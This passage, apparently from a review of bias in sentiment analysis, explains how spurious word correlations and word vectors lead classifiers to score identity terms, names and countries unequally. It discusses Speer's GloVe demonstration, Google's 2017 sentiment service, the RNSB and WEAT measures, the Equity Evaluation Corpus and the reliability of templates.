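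They also found at least one biased word in 95% of 9,600 Chinese texts labelled for sentiment. This is roughly what one would expect if people express feelings with words that mean good and bad, though Gardner and colleagues would find the figure alarming.

### Informative words and words that should not change the label

The second reading of that figure depends on a distinction that word counts can't make. Wang and Culotta (2020) drew this distinction in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, before "Competency Problems" appeared. In their film-review classifier, "enjoyable" and "Spielberg" pushed predictions towards positive, while "failure" and "Seagal", the name of an action-film actor, pushed them towards negative. "Seagal" had a larger weight than "failure". Wang and Culotta call a correlation genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word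 to help determine the label. The correlation for "enjoyable" is genuine by this definition, but the one for "Spielberg" isn't, because replacing his name with another director's wouldn't change the reviewer's opinion.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, used this to object directly to Gardner and colleagues. A word is informative if a label is more or less common in sentences with the word than in sentences without it. The label is invariant to a word if replacing the word would never change the correct label. Gardner and colleagues object to informative words of every kind, but Eisenstein shows that neither informativeness nor invariance can be inferred from the other.

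Suppose reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, so that 60% of the sentences about pizza are positive. The word "pizza" then helps predict the label, but "The sushi was amazing" is just as positive as "The pizza was amazing". Suppose also that reviewers write "wasn't delicious" exactly as often as "was delicious". Half the sentences with "delicious" are then positive, so the word doesn't predict the label and passes the test of Gardner and colleagues. But replacing it with "disappointing" reverses the label every time.

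Eisenstein also points out that nobody writes reviews with that much negation. For every word to be uninformative about the label, a collection would need a perfect balance between foods and opinions and another between negated and plain statements, and each added rule of grammar would require more balances. Real text almost never has them, even when no collector is biased. A significance test on word counts will therefore flag many words, and someone who knows the task has to decide which ones matter.

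Eisenstein still considers correlations like the one for "pizza" a real danger. The word is informative but should not change the label, and the correlation is likely to fail to hold in other data because other reviewers could easily dislike pizza. The correlation for "amazing" is safer, since it is hard to imagine reviewers using that word as criticism.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Negation is a harder case. "Not" is informative in many datasets, so a classifier that ignores it is faulty, but so is one that outputs "negative" whenever the word occurs. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) describes such cases with two probabilities from the theory of causation.

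Given a sentence that has both the word and the label, the probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the word with another that fits would change the correct label. Given a sentence that has neither, the probability of sufficiency is the chance that inserting the word would produce the label. "Spielberg" scores low on both. "Not" often scores high on necessity, since removing it from "not good" reverses the meaning, but low on sufficiency, since adding it to a sentence may shift the label either way or leave it unchanged.

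Joshi and colleagues conclude that a model should depend on words like "not", but that it errs if it depends on them alone. They define spuriousness as one minus the probability of sufficiency, averaged over contexts. They admit that, read strictly, this definition makes every word spurious, since some context can always make a word insufficient to determine the label. They nearly agree with Gardner and colleagues on that point, but disagree about the remedy.

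Their experiments, again on inference, compared an irrelevant feature, a pair of exclamation marks added to some examples, with a necessary one, the degree to which the two sentences share words. They grouped the examples by each feature, balanced the labels within each group, trained a model on one group and tested it on the other. The choice of training group made little difference for the exclamation marks. But a model trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap pairs, even though overlap did not predict the label during training. Accuracy also fell sharply when they erased word overlap from the model's internal representation, but hardly at all when they erased the exclamation marks. Balancing or deleting a feature is therefore a reasonable way to treat "Spielberg" but a poor way to treat "not".

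### The limits of balancing

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, assume for the sake of argument that every single-word correlation is spurious. Their toy dataset has four texts: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears in one positive text and one negative text. A model can still memorize that "very good" means positive, and will then misclassify "not very good". So collectors would have to balance pairs of words too, and by the same reasoning triples and longer combinations. Once they have balanced every combination up to the length of the longest text, the labels are random and a model has nothing to learn.

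Their second objection is that people need the correlations. Speakers leave much of what they mean unsaid, and listeners infer it from likely defaults, such as that somebody who received a gift was pleased. A model without such defaults would be worse at interpreting language.

Schwartz and Stanovsky do report a sentiment example that supports the original worry. They gave a model trained on film reviews the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which doesn't reveal whether the writer was pleased. The model labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence, and three methods for tracing its prediction each placed "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. One example can't show how common the problem is. They propose letting models decline to answer when the text is unclear.

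The critics who defend word correlations most firmly make an exception for social groups, and so for words such as "gay". They argue that developers have good reason to stop a model from learning a default about these groups, because the default does harm.

### Newer evidence

Researchers still use the count of skewed words to measure data quality. *ToMATO* (2025), a test of whether language models can track what characters believe and want, reports that 1.16% of the words in its answer options are biased, compared with 3.34% to 6.04% in three similar tests. It uses a cutoff of *z* = 1.96 and doesn't correct for the number of words, so chance alone could produce percentages of this size, which makes them weak evidence about the quality of the tests.

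*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested separately whether a word pattern predicts the label in the data and whether a classifier uses it. A language model proposed word patterns, and the researchers kept those that predicted a label in two separate parts of the training data. Another language model then rewrote texts to remove a pattern while preserving the correct label. If the classifier's prediction changed, it had been relying on the pattern.

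For film reviews, all the surviving patterns were sentiment words. One group, which included "amazing" and "astonishing", had a positive label 83% of the time. Thirteen patterns from two review datasets occurred often enough to test, and the classifier relied on none of them. The average shift was less than one percentage point.

The result shows that the classifier does not depend on one particular word of praise when others remain. That is less than Gardner and colleagues would ask for, but it is what a user of the classifier needs. The result does not show that the classifier ignores sentiment words. The rewriting had to keep the review positive, so it presumably replaced "amazing" with other praise, and a long review contains plenty besides. The result also comes from one training run of one model.

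The result was the opposite for comments labelled for toxicity. Removing terms for sexual orientation lowered the predicted probability of "toxic" by about 49 points, and removing religious words lowered it by about 43. Ravuru and Srivastava note that the edits often removed several patterns at once, so these figures are upper limits on the effect of each pattern. The contrast with the film reviews is still very large, and it matches the distinction Eisenstein drew.

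### "Courageous", "deaf" and "gay"

The two sides disagree about the data for "courageous" but largely agree about the classifier. If 85% of the sentences with the word are positive, Gardner and colleagues would call that an artifact of how the data was collected. Eisenstein would attribute it to the word's meaning, since replacing "courageous" with "tall" ought to lower the score. Both would object to a classifier that labels "Nobody could call him courageous" positive.

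The two standards differ more sharply on "deaf". Suppose that films with deaf characters tend to be good, so that 60% of the review sentences with "deaf" are positive. The competency standard treats this as a skew to remove, but under invariance it is harmless, and a classifier that also labels 60% of the sentences positive may be entirely correct. A classifier that had to split them evenly would mislabel at least one in ten. A classifier is biased when replacing "deaf" with "hearing" changes its prediction but not the sentiment of the sentence. Unlike a profile, a swap test can detect this. When "deaf" is figurative, as in "deaf to our complaints", the word is necessary for the negative label, and a classifier should respond to it.

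People generally agree that "gay" should not predict the label, but for different reasons. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) surveyed 287 papers and found four common grounds for calling a correlation spurious: it fails on new data (44% of the papers), it is irrelevant to the task (36%), it does harm (28%), or a human would not use it (18%). Only 4% used a causal definition. The choice of grounds matters if hostile posts often mention gay people on every site and in every year, because the correlation would then hold up on new data. A developer who cared only about that would keep it, but one concerned with relevance or harm would still want to remove it, because "My brother is gay" expresses no hostility however many hostile posts contain the word. But when "gay" is used as an insult, as in "This phone is so gay", the word itself expresses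 contempt, so an auditor has to set such sentences aside before swapping words.

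## Classifiers built on word vectors

Skewed labelled sentences can skew a classifier. But a classifier that takes word vectors as its input, a common design in the 2010s, can also score "Mexican" far below "Italian" when nobody has labelled either word or any sentence containing them.

A word vector, also called a word embedding, is a list of numbers that represents one word. A program computes the vectors from text so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. "Tuesday" and "Thursday" have nearly the same vector because people write them in the same kinds of sentence. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A word has one vector for all its senses, so the vector for "black" reflects its use for both chess pieces and people. Since computing good vectors takes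 hundreds of gigabytes of text, most developers download ready-made ones. Two popular sets are GloVe, which comes in a version based on web pages, and word2vec, based on Google News.

### Speer's demonstration

In July 2017 Robyn Speer, a developer of ConceptNet's word vectors, built a classifier of this kind in the project's tutorial *How to make a racist AI without really trying*. The tutorial uses the most ordinary option at every step. Speer downloaded GloVe vectors, which represent each of 1.9 million words as 300 numbers, and a standard list of positive and negative words by Hu and Liu. Speer then trained a logistic regression on 90% of the listed words to distinguish positive words from negative ones. The model multiplies each of a word's 300 numbers by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability that the word is positive. It classified 95% of the remaining listed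 words correctly.

The score for a word is the logarithm of the odds that it is positive. At 0 the two labels are equally likely, and at 2 positive is about seven times as likely as negative. "World-famous" scores 6.9, "fragile" −4.0 and "totalitarian" −10.9. To score a sentence, Speer simply averaged the scores of its words, which puts "this example is pretty cool" at 3.9 and "meh, this example sucks" at −1.2. Then came sentences that express no feeling about anyone:

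| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| Let's go get Italian food | 2.04 |
| Let's go get Chinese food | 1.41 |
| Let's go get Mexican food | 0.39 |
| My name is Emily | 2.23 |
| My name is Heather | 1.40 |
| My name is Yvette | 0.98 |
| My name is Shaniqua | −0.47 |

Averaging the scores of the words in a sentence makes the differences between words look smaller than they are. The sentences about Emily and Shaniqua are 2.7 apart but differ in only one word of four, so the names themselves must be 10.8 apart. "Italian" and "Mexican" differ by 9.9 (the program splits "Let's" in two, so it averages six pieces). Both gaps are about as large as the one between "world-famous" and "fragile".

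Six of the seven sentences still score above zero, so counting positive and negative labels would miss most of the shift, but averaging scores over many texts would reveal it. Speer had noticed the shift earlier in restaurant reviews, where Mexican restaurants got lower scores for no good reason.

Seven sentences could be an unrepresentative sample, so Speer also scored 153 first names in four groups. The lists of typically white and typically Black American names came from a 2017 paper in *Science* by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, and Speer added Hispanic names and Arab or Muslim names. White names generally scored higher and Black names lower. The *F*-statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, was 13.0. If the groups did not differ, a value that high would occur about once in eight million tries.

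Group membership accounts for only 21% of the variation in the name scores. "Hank", from the white list, scores 0.4, lower than "Mohammed" at 0.8 and much lower than "Alya" at 3.9. A single name's score is therefore poor evidence of how the classifier treats a group, and testing only two or three names can produce almost any pattern.

### Why the scores differ

The training list contains no names of ethnic groups. The classifier learns weights that separate positive words from negative ones, and it applies the same weights to any other word's vector. Suppose web pages often mention Mexicans in connection with crime and border police, and Italians in connection with restaurants and holidays. The vector for "Mexican" will then share some features with the vectors of negative words, and "Mexican" will score lower than "Italian".

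The classifier also gets its correct answers this way. One of the test words was the misspelling "disapointment", which scored −8.7 because people use it in the same places as the correct spelling. From the vectors alone, the classifier cannot distinguish words with similar meanings from words that only appear in similar contexts. The 95% accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either, since every test word came from the same list of good and bad words.

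Speer added 800 neutral words and a strong preference for the neutral label, but the results hardly changed, which suggests that the original lack of a neutral label did not cause them.

Switching to word2vec vectors raised the *F*-statistic to 15.6, so vectors trained on news text were no less biased than those trained on web text. Switching to ConceptNet Numberbatch, Speer's own vectors, lowered it to 3.8. These vectors are adjusted to remove some ethnic and gender associations. A small difference between the groups remained, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 1% of the time.

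Accuracy on the listed words also rose, to 97.5%, and Speer concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The experiment shows only that a developer could get both at once with a free download. Numberbatch also draws on a database of general knowledge, which could by itself explain the higher accuracy. The ConceptNet project also used the name lists to check its own vectors, so they were not an independent test.

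Another remedy in the tutorial is to drop the vectors and count only the words on the list. Such a classifier recognizes fewer words and inherits any biases of the people who made the list. SentiStrength, a word-list tool, lists both "gay" and "queer" as negative. Speer also suggests having a person review the predicted word scores and set the unwanted ones to zero.

### Google's sentiment service in October 2017

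Three months later, a commercial product showed a similar fault. Google's Cloud Natural Language service, in public testing since July 2016, scored the sentiment of a text from −1 to 1. Andrew Thompson tested it with short statements for Motherboard's *Google’s Sentiment Analyzer Thinks Being Gay Is Bad* (2017). "I'm Christian" got a positive score and "I'm a Sikh" a higher one, but "I'm a Jew" scored slightly negative. Statements about being homosexual or a gay black woman also scored negative, while a statement about being a dog scored neutral.

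Other outlets soon published figures of their own. The following scores come from Mashable's *Google's AI has some seriously messed up opinions about homosexuality* (2017), Engadget's *Google's sentiment analysis API is just as biased as humans* (2017) and PinkNews' *Google’s new artificial intelligence bot thinks gay people are bad* (2017):

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| I'm straight | 0 or 0.1 |
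| I'm queer | −0.1 |
| I'm black | −0.1 |
| I'm a jew | −0.1 |
| I'm gay | −0.2 |
| gay people | −0.2 |
| I'm homosexual | −0.4 |
| I'm a homosexual | −0.5 |

Mashable also found that "white power" scored a neutral 0.0.

Google apologized the same day. A spokesperson told Motherboard that the company works hard to avoid bias but doesn't always succeed, and said of this case, "we are sorry." Matsakis reported in *Google Is Sorry its Sentiment Analyzer is Biased* that the company promised to correct the specific case and build more inclusive algorithms. Shortly after the story came out, the score for "I'm black" had already moved to 0.0, but the score for "I'm a jew" had dropped to −0.2.

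The reporters chose a handful of texts and published the striking ones, so the episode doesn't show how often the service went wrong. But when the statements are treated as swap tests, the differences in score are hard to attribute to anything other than the identity words. "I'm straight" and "I'm homosexual" have the same form and express no feeling, yet their scores differ by 0.4 to 0.5 on a scale with a range of 2. Even −0.1 would count as negative under the cutoff of 0.05 that some researchers use.

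Google declined to say how it had trained the service, so outsiders couldn't tell whether word vectors were responsible. Unlike Speer's classifier, it reliably treated people's names as neutral. But Motherboard offered a similar explanation for how it treated "Jew". Hate sites tended to write "Jew", while news sites more often wrote "Jewish", so a program trained on web text would learn "Jew" from more hostile passages. The gap between "gay" and "homosexual" would fit this explanation if hostile writers prefer "homosexual".

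Eddie Ungless read the report before starting a doctorate and proposed a more rigorous test, according to the blog post *TL;DR Queerphobia in Sentiment Analysis* (2023). In *Potential Pitfalls With Automatic Sentiment Analysis* (2023), Ungless, Ross and Belle ran 29,472 template sentences with 30 identity terms through six tools, including Google's service. The most common queer identity terms no longer affected the scores from Google and Amazon, but rarer ones such as "demisexual" still did. The term "same gender loving", which some Black people use for themselves, also affected the scores, apparently because of the word "loving". Ungless and colleagues suspect superficial debiasing, in which a company neutralizes a list of words. This is close to Speer's suggestion of setting unwanted scores to zero by hand, and it protects only the people whose words are on the list.

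### A single number for a set of vectors

Speer's *F*-statistic compares groups of names. For identity terms themselves, such as nationalities and religions, Sweeney and Najafian, in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings* (2019), proposed a measure called relative negative sentiment bias, or RNSB. It starts with almost the same classifier, a logistic regression trained on Hu and Liu's list. The classifier gives each of *t* identity terms a probability *f*ᵢ of being negative. Dividing each probability by their sum gives shares that add up to one:

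*p*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ / (*f*₁ + … + *f*ₜ)

Sweeney and Najafian argue that identity terms are neutral, so no term should have a larger share than another, and each share should be 1/*t*. RNSB is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another, between the actual shares and these equal ones:

RNSB = sum over all terms of *p*ᵢ × ln(*t* × *p*ᵢ)

The measure is 0 when all the shares are equal, and its largest possible value with three terms is ln 3, or about 1.10. As an example, suppose the probabilities are 0.60 for "Mexican", 0.15 for "Chinese" and 0.05 for "Italian" (these figures are invented). Dividing each by their sum, 0.80, gives shares of 0.75, 0.1875 and 0.0625. "Mexican" contributes 0.75 × ln(2.25), or 0.608, and the other two contribute −0.108 and −0.105, for a total of about 0.40.

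RNSB depends only on each word's share of the total negative probability. If the three probabilities were 0.06, 0.015 and 0.005, the classifier would be almost sure that all three words were positive, but RNSB would still be 0.40. If all three were 0.9, RNSB would be 0, but a classifier that rates every nationality as negative would still be harmful. Anyone who reports RNSB should therefore also report the probabilities.

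Sweeney and Najafian computed it for three sets of vectors:

| Identity terms | GloVe | word2vec | ConceptNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| National origin | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Religion | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

ConceptNet again has the lowest values. But GloVe is more than three times as biased as word2vec in this test, whereas word2vec was slightly more biased in Speer's. The two tests use different words and formulas, and possibly different versions of GloVe, so neither ranking is enough to determine which set is safer for a given use.

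The documentation of WEFE, a software library for measuring bias in word vectors, repeats the national-origin test with one version of GloVe. The total is 0.63, close to the original. Averaged over 500 runs, the probability of being negative is 0.78 for "Indian", 0.50 for "Mexican" and 0.49 for "Russian", but only 0.02 for "Chinese" and 0.01 for "Italian". It is higher for "American", at 0.23, than for "Filipino", at 0.08, so the scores don't simply reflect how much prejudice each group faces. "Indian" may score badly partly because American texts also use the word for Native Americans, often when describing wars.

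The result also depends on how the vectors are scaled. In another of WEFE's examples, which compares words for women and men, rescaling all vectors to the same length cuts the result from about 0.11 to 0.01. Shorter vectors tend to push the probabilities towards one half, which makes the shares more equal. Part of the gap between GloVe and ConceptNet could therefore come from the scale of their vectors.

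### Does bias in the vectors predict bias in the application?

Sweeney and Najafian present their measure as a way to choose the vectors with the least risk of discrimination in an application. This assumes that a system built on less biased vectors will be less biased. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) knew of no research that had confirmed this assumption, so they tested it in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*.

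They used the most common measure of bias in word vectors, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares cosines to test, for example, whether career words lie closer to words for men than family words do. For each experiment they made many versions of a set of vectors, some less biased and some deliberately more biased, either by removing certain sentences from the training text or by moving chosen pairs of words closer together or further apart after training. They then trained a full system on each version and measured how much better it worked for one group than for another. If WEAT predicts bias in applications, the WEAT score and this performance gap should rise and fall together.

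Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that bias measured in word vectors mostly did not correlate with bias in the applications that used them. In coreference resolution, where a program works out whom a pronoun refers to, there was a moderate correlation with word2vec vectors but none with fastText, which builds word vectors from fragments of words. English hate-speech detection showed no overall relationship. For the share of hateful tweets that the system found, the correlation was positive when the researchers had moved words within the vector space and negative when they had removed sentences from the text used to train the vectors. Spanish hate-speech detection showed no reliable positive correlation. The researchers advise developers to test the application itself for bias.

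Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, replied that the intrinsic and extrinsic metrics being compared had often measured different biases. For example, one WEAT list concerns mathematics and the arts, while the coreference test concerns occupations such as physician and secretary. They repeated the analysis with 45 sets of vectors, taking the word lists from the application's test data. They also included a version of RNSB adapted to compare two groups of words.

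For coreference, the correlations between WEAT and the system's bias rose from between −0.22 and 0.11 with the original lists to between 0.83 and 0.91 with the matched lists. The correlations for RNSB reached 0.56 to 0.67, but systems with similar RNSB values still differed widely in their bias. For hate speech, matching the lists barely helped, and no correlation with either measure was above 0.33. Katô and Miyao suggest that this is because a hateful word does not by itself make a tweet hateful. The coreference test depends on whether a program links a particular job to "he" or "she", which is much closer to what the vector measures test.

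Neither study tested sentiment, and their results probably apply differently to different classifiers. The objection is weak for Speer's classifier because it scores a sentence by averaging the scores of its words. Replacing "Italian" with "Mexican" in a sentence of *n* words always lowers the sentence's score by the difference between the two words' scores, divided by *n*. A classifier that learns from whole labelled sentences can reduce or reverse what the vectors contribute, so it is probably closer to the hate-speech case.

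*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports that a measure of a language model's internal bias correlated strongly with bias in an application when both were computed on the same dataset, but not when the datasets differed. A developer therefore needs the application's test data to get a useful measure from the vectors. With those data, it is usually simpler to test the finished classifier, for instance by swapping names in real sentences.

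## Gender, race and country words in fixed sentence patterns

Templates are an easy way to test a finished classifier, because every group of people appears in the same sentences. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, used them to test 219 systems, while earlier work had mostly looked at one or two. Their test set, the Equity Evaluation Corpus (EEC), is still a common benchmark, and much of the later criticism of templates starts from it.

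### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

The EEC has 11 templates, each with a slot for a person. Seven also have a slot for an emotion word, as in "The conversation with ___ was ___". The other four, such as "I saw ___ in the market", express no feeling.

Sixty names and phrases go into the person slot. Forty are first names from the same *Science* paper as two of Speer's name lists, ten each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. The other twenty form ten matched pairs, such as "my daughter" and "my son". Each emotional template takes twenty emotion words, five each for anger, fear, joy and sadness, which gives 60 × 20 = 1,200 sentences. Each neutral template gives 60, and the total across all templates is 8,640.

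Fifty teams had entered the systems in SemEval-2018 Task 1, a competition on measuring feelings in tweets. Each system scored a text from 0 to 1, either for the intensity of one emotion or for valence (how positive the writer feels). The organizers sent out the EEC as a second test set without saying where it came from and explained it only after the competition, so no team could adjust its system to do well on it.

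The EEC's sentences aren't labeled with correct scores, because a swap test doesn't need them. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) describes the EEC as a stress test, not a representation of any population.

The templates and emotion words combine in 7 × 20 + 4 = 144 ways. For each combination, Kiritchenko and Mohammad made eleven gender comparisons. Ten used the matched phrases, and one compared the average score for all the women's names with the average for all the men's names. That makes 1,584 pairs of scores per system. For race, they made one comparison per combination, between the average scores for the twenty Black names and the twenty white names, which makes 144 pairs.

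They then applied a paired t-test to each system. If *d* is the average difference within the pairs, *s* the standard deviation of those differences and *n* the number of pairs, then

*t* = *d* / (*s* / √*n*).

Testing 219 systems for both gender and race bias takes 438 tests. With a Bonferroni correction for that number, a system needs a *t* of about 3.9 to count as biased. Because the gender test uses 1,584 pairs, an average difference of only about a tenth of the standard deviation is enough to reach that threshold.

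The test counts each pair as separate evidence, although the same eleven comparisons of people recur in all 144 combinations. If a system scores "my wife" oddly, that can affect 144 pairs. A significant result is therefore good evidence about these words, but weaker evidence about how a system treats women and men in general.

### Results by emotion, gender and race

The table gives the number of systems with a significant difference in each direction. The rest had none.

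| Score | Systems | Higher for women | Higher for men | Higher for Black names | Higher for white names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 21 | 13 | 28 | 7 |
| Fear | 46 | 12 | 23 | 29 | 12 |
| Joy | 45 | 25 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
| Sadness | 46 | 18 | 16 | 35 | 5 |
| Valence | 36 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 29 |

In total, 167 systems (76%) scored one gender significantly higher and 186 (85%) scored one race significantly higher.

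Most systems predicted more anger, fear and sadness for sentences with Black names, and more joy and higher valence for sentences with white names. This is consistent with the systems associating Black names with negative feeling in general.

The results for gender are harder to interpret, because with this many emotions to choose from, some stereotype will fit almost any result. Kiritchenko and Mohammad relate the results to the stereotypes that women are more emotional and that situations involving men are more frightening. But the results fit other stereotypes badly. Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, describe a 1976 experiment in which people watched the same infant react and tended to call the reaction anger if they believed the infant was a boy, and fear if they believed it was a girl. The 2018 systems leaned the opposite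 way, associating anger more with women and fear more with men.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad left the causes to later research, but they also tested a simple system of their own, trained only on single words in the competition's training tweets. Its race differences were tiny, within a range of 0.002, and except for joy they went in the opposite direction from those of most other systems. The common racial pattern therefore probably came from outside the tweets. Many teams had added ready-made resources such as word lists and models trained on large collections of text, and Speer had already shown that word vectors alone can produce such a pattern in a classifier.

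### How large the differences were

Kiritchenko and Mohammad report that average differences stayed below 0.03 for the systems with a significant result. They averaged the pairs in which women scored higher separately from the pairs in which men did. Among the valence systems that favoured women, for example, women's sentences scored 0.023 higher on average in the first group and 0.013 lower in the second. These differences partly cancel, so the overall shift is smaller than either average suggests. The averages for race were smaller still. In the valence systems that favoured white names, sentences with those names scored 0.011 higher on average in the pairs where they had the higher score.

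The largest difference any system showed for a single sentence pair was 0.34. A system with a small average difference can still score a particular sentence very differently when "mom" replaces "dad".

A system's scores could vary with gender even when the test found no significant difference. The 12 anger systems without a significant gender difference had average differences of about 0.04 in each direction, roughly twice as large as those of the systems that counted as biased. Their scores changed a lot when the person in the sentence changed, but in no consistent direction. Most of the systems without a significant difference also did badly on real tweets, so choosing a system because it passed this test would often have meant choosing a poor one.

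On the neutral templates alone, far fewer systems had a significant difference (for valence, 5 of 36 instead of 31). The main reason is probably that only 44 pairs remain, since the average differences were no smaller, and in most cases slightly larger.

### What a small, consistent difference means in use

Whether a shift of 0.02 matters depends on how the scores are used. Suppose a support desk gives priority to messages with an anger score above 0.7. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, raising the scores of women's messages by 0.02 would give priority to 32% of them instead of 30%. Few customers would notice, but the shift would always put the same group at a disadvantage.

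The shift distorts a comparison of averages much more. Say a researcher compares 10,000 posts about women with 10,000 about men, and the scores in each set have a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is 0.2 × √(2/10,000), or 0.0028. Even if people wrote about women and men in the same way, a classifier with a shift of 0.02 would produce a difference of about seven standard errors. Collecting more posts would make the false finding look more certain. Random errors, like those of the systems that erred in both directions, would mostly average out.

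A shift measured on short templates may not be the same size in real posts. Kiritchenko and Mohammad point out that longer texts can contain several gendered words, whose effects may add up. Longer texts also contain more other words, which can mask those effects.

Newer models may behave differently from the 2018 systems. Herbert and colleagues took 1,000 written descriptions of photographs, swapped the gender in each, and had six language models, including GPT-5-mini, pick the person's emotions from a list of 26. Of the 155 comparisons between men and women that they could compute, only four were significant at the 5% level, compared with about eight expected by chance, and none of the four came from GPT-5-mini. But they compared the totals for men and women without matching each description to its gender-swapped version, and such a test can easily miss a small, consistent shift like the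 one Kiritchenko and Mohammad found.

### Occupations

In *Good Secretaries, Bad Truck Drivers?*, Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi (2019) used a single template, "___ is a ___", with a person in one slot and an occupation in the other. They combined 20 pairs of phrases, such as "this boy" and "this girl", with 20 occupations to make 800 sentences, none of which is meant to express a feeling.

They trained three models on the same film-review sentences, each labelled positive or negative. One model only counted words, one processed GloVe vectors in sequence, and one was BERT. The table gives each model's accuracy on other film reviews, and its average probability of "positive" for sentences about women minus its average for sentences about men.

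| Model | Accuracy | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 82.7% | +0.035 |
| GloVe vectors in sequence | 84.1% | +0.077 |
| BERT | 93.0% | −0.040 |

All three differences are significant. The two simpler models plausibly learned theirs from the training labels, which averaged 0.599 for sentences with a word for a woman and 0.535 for sentences with a word for a man (1 is positive and 0 negative).

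BERT was trained on the same labels but showed the opposite gap, which Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi suggest may come from its earlier training on general text. But half of BERT's average gap of −0.040 comes from one of the twenty word pairs. Sentences with "spinster" scored 0.404 lower than sentences with "bachelor", which contributes −0.020 to the average. "Spinster" is also a poor test word because it is disparaging and "bachelor" is not, so a lower score may be correct.

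A control experiment also provides evidence against a general preference for men. When Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi replaced the occupation with "person", as in "This woman is a person", BERT scored the women's sentences 0.039 higher than the men's. So the occupations must have changed the result. The women's sentences scored furthest below the men's for flight attendants (−0.132), bartenders (−0.126) and clerks (−0.116), and furthest above them for pilots. A model that gave women lower scores for working in men's jobs would not produce this pattern, since most pilots are men and most flight attendants and clerks are women.

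The gaps between occupations were much larger than the gaps between genders. BERT gave sentences about scientists an average probability of 0.99 and sentences about truck drivers 0.34. "Truck driver" came last in all three models, and BERT's scores tended to rise with an occupation's average pay. "Secretary" ranked first in the word-count model and second in the one with GloVe vectors because the training data included favourable reviews of *Secretary*, a 2002 film. BERT did not make this mistake.

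### A film from France and a film from Afghanistan

Developers have used the same film-review data to train one of the most popular sentiment classifiers. It is built on DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT, and gets 91.3% of the test reviews right. Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, the model card (description) published with the classifier, warns that it gives "This film was filmed in France" a 0.89 probability of being positive, but only 0.08 if the country is Afghanistan, although neither sentence expresses an opinion of the film.

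Neither of the model's two labels is right for such a sentence. Every training example counted as either positive or negative, so training never rewarded a probability near 0.5. With a third label, the model could assign most of the probability to "neutral" for both countries, and any remaining difference between them would rarely change the label.

But a neutral label would not remove the association. The lack of one explains why the probabilities are so extreme, but not why France scores as positive and Afghanistan as negative. Adding neutral words to the training list did not remove the bias in Speer's classifier.

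The model also does badly on neutral sentences unrelated to countries or social groups. In Language Log's *Annals of AI bias* (2023), the linguist Mark Liberman reports that it rated a suggestion to go out for barbecue as negative with a probability of 0.984, and "Let's go eat babies" as positive with a probability of 0.972. One of his readers found that it rated wanting to buy a car as negative and having bought one as positive. Because the model gives extreme scores to many kinds of plain statements, a single low score for a country is weak evidence of prejudice. A pattern across many countries would be stronger evidence. The model card links to Aurélien Géron's map of the scores for every country, where India's high score doesn't fit a simple division into rich and poor countries.

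Language Log reported that the model was downloaded 3.7 million times in one month of 2023, and companies still offer it. Microsoft's *distilbert base uncased finetuned sst 2 english*, a page in its model catalogue, repeats the warning about France and Afghanistan. Cloudflare's *distilbert-sst-2-int8* describes a version that customers can run on Cloudflare's servers.

### Rewording the templates

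If a template measures how a classifier treats women and men, a slightly different wording should give about the same result. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, tested this with the seven emotional templates of the EEC. They wrote 40 rewordings, such as changing "The situation makes ___ feel ___" to "___ is feeling ___ due to the situation". They then trained one model, based on RoBERTa (a variant of BERT), on the valence tweets from the 2018 competition and ran the paired t-test on each template separately.

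With the original wording, the model scored men significantly higher on six templates and showed no significant difference on the seventh. The result changed for 13 of the 40 rewordings. A significant difference disappeared in nine, appeared in three, and reversed in one, where women scored higher.

This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on one template, but less so for the EEC as a whole. Of the 40 rewordings, 28 still favoured men, 11 showed no significant difference and only one favoured women, so pooling them would lead to the same conclusion as the originals. A result that was already close to the significance threshold may also have lost significance after changing very little. Some rewordings also change the meaning. One turns "___ feels ___" into "___ is dealing with a ___ situation", which describes an event instead of a feeling and needs different emotion words.

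Seshadri and colleagues found much larger effects in other tasks. In one, a language model fills in a blank, and they measured the share of positive traits that it associates more with men than with women. The share was 22% with the template "___ is ___", 67% when "was" replaced "is", and 6% with "can be described as". When they reworded templates from a toxicity detection test set that Dixon and colleagues had started, the differences between groups in missed toxic comments more than doubled, while the differences in false alarms fell by a quarter.

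Templates can also give misleading results when they name a group that writers usually leave unnamed. In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) put words for six racial and ethnic groups into three sets of templates and classified the sentences with models from the RoBERTa, OPT, Llama and Mistral families. On one set, most models wrongly labelled positive or neutral sentences about white people as negative more often than sentences about the other groups. The researchers suspect that models make more errors on unusual text, and doubt that the models are prejudiced against white people. American texts often mention that somebody is Black but seldom that somebody is white, so "a white cartoonist" is an unusual phrase.

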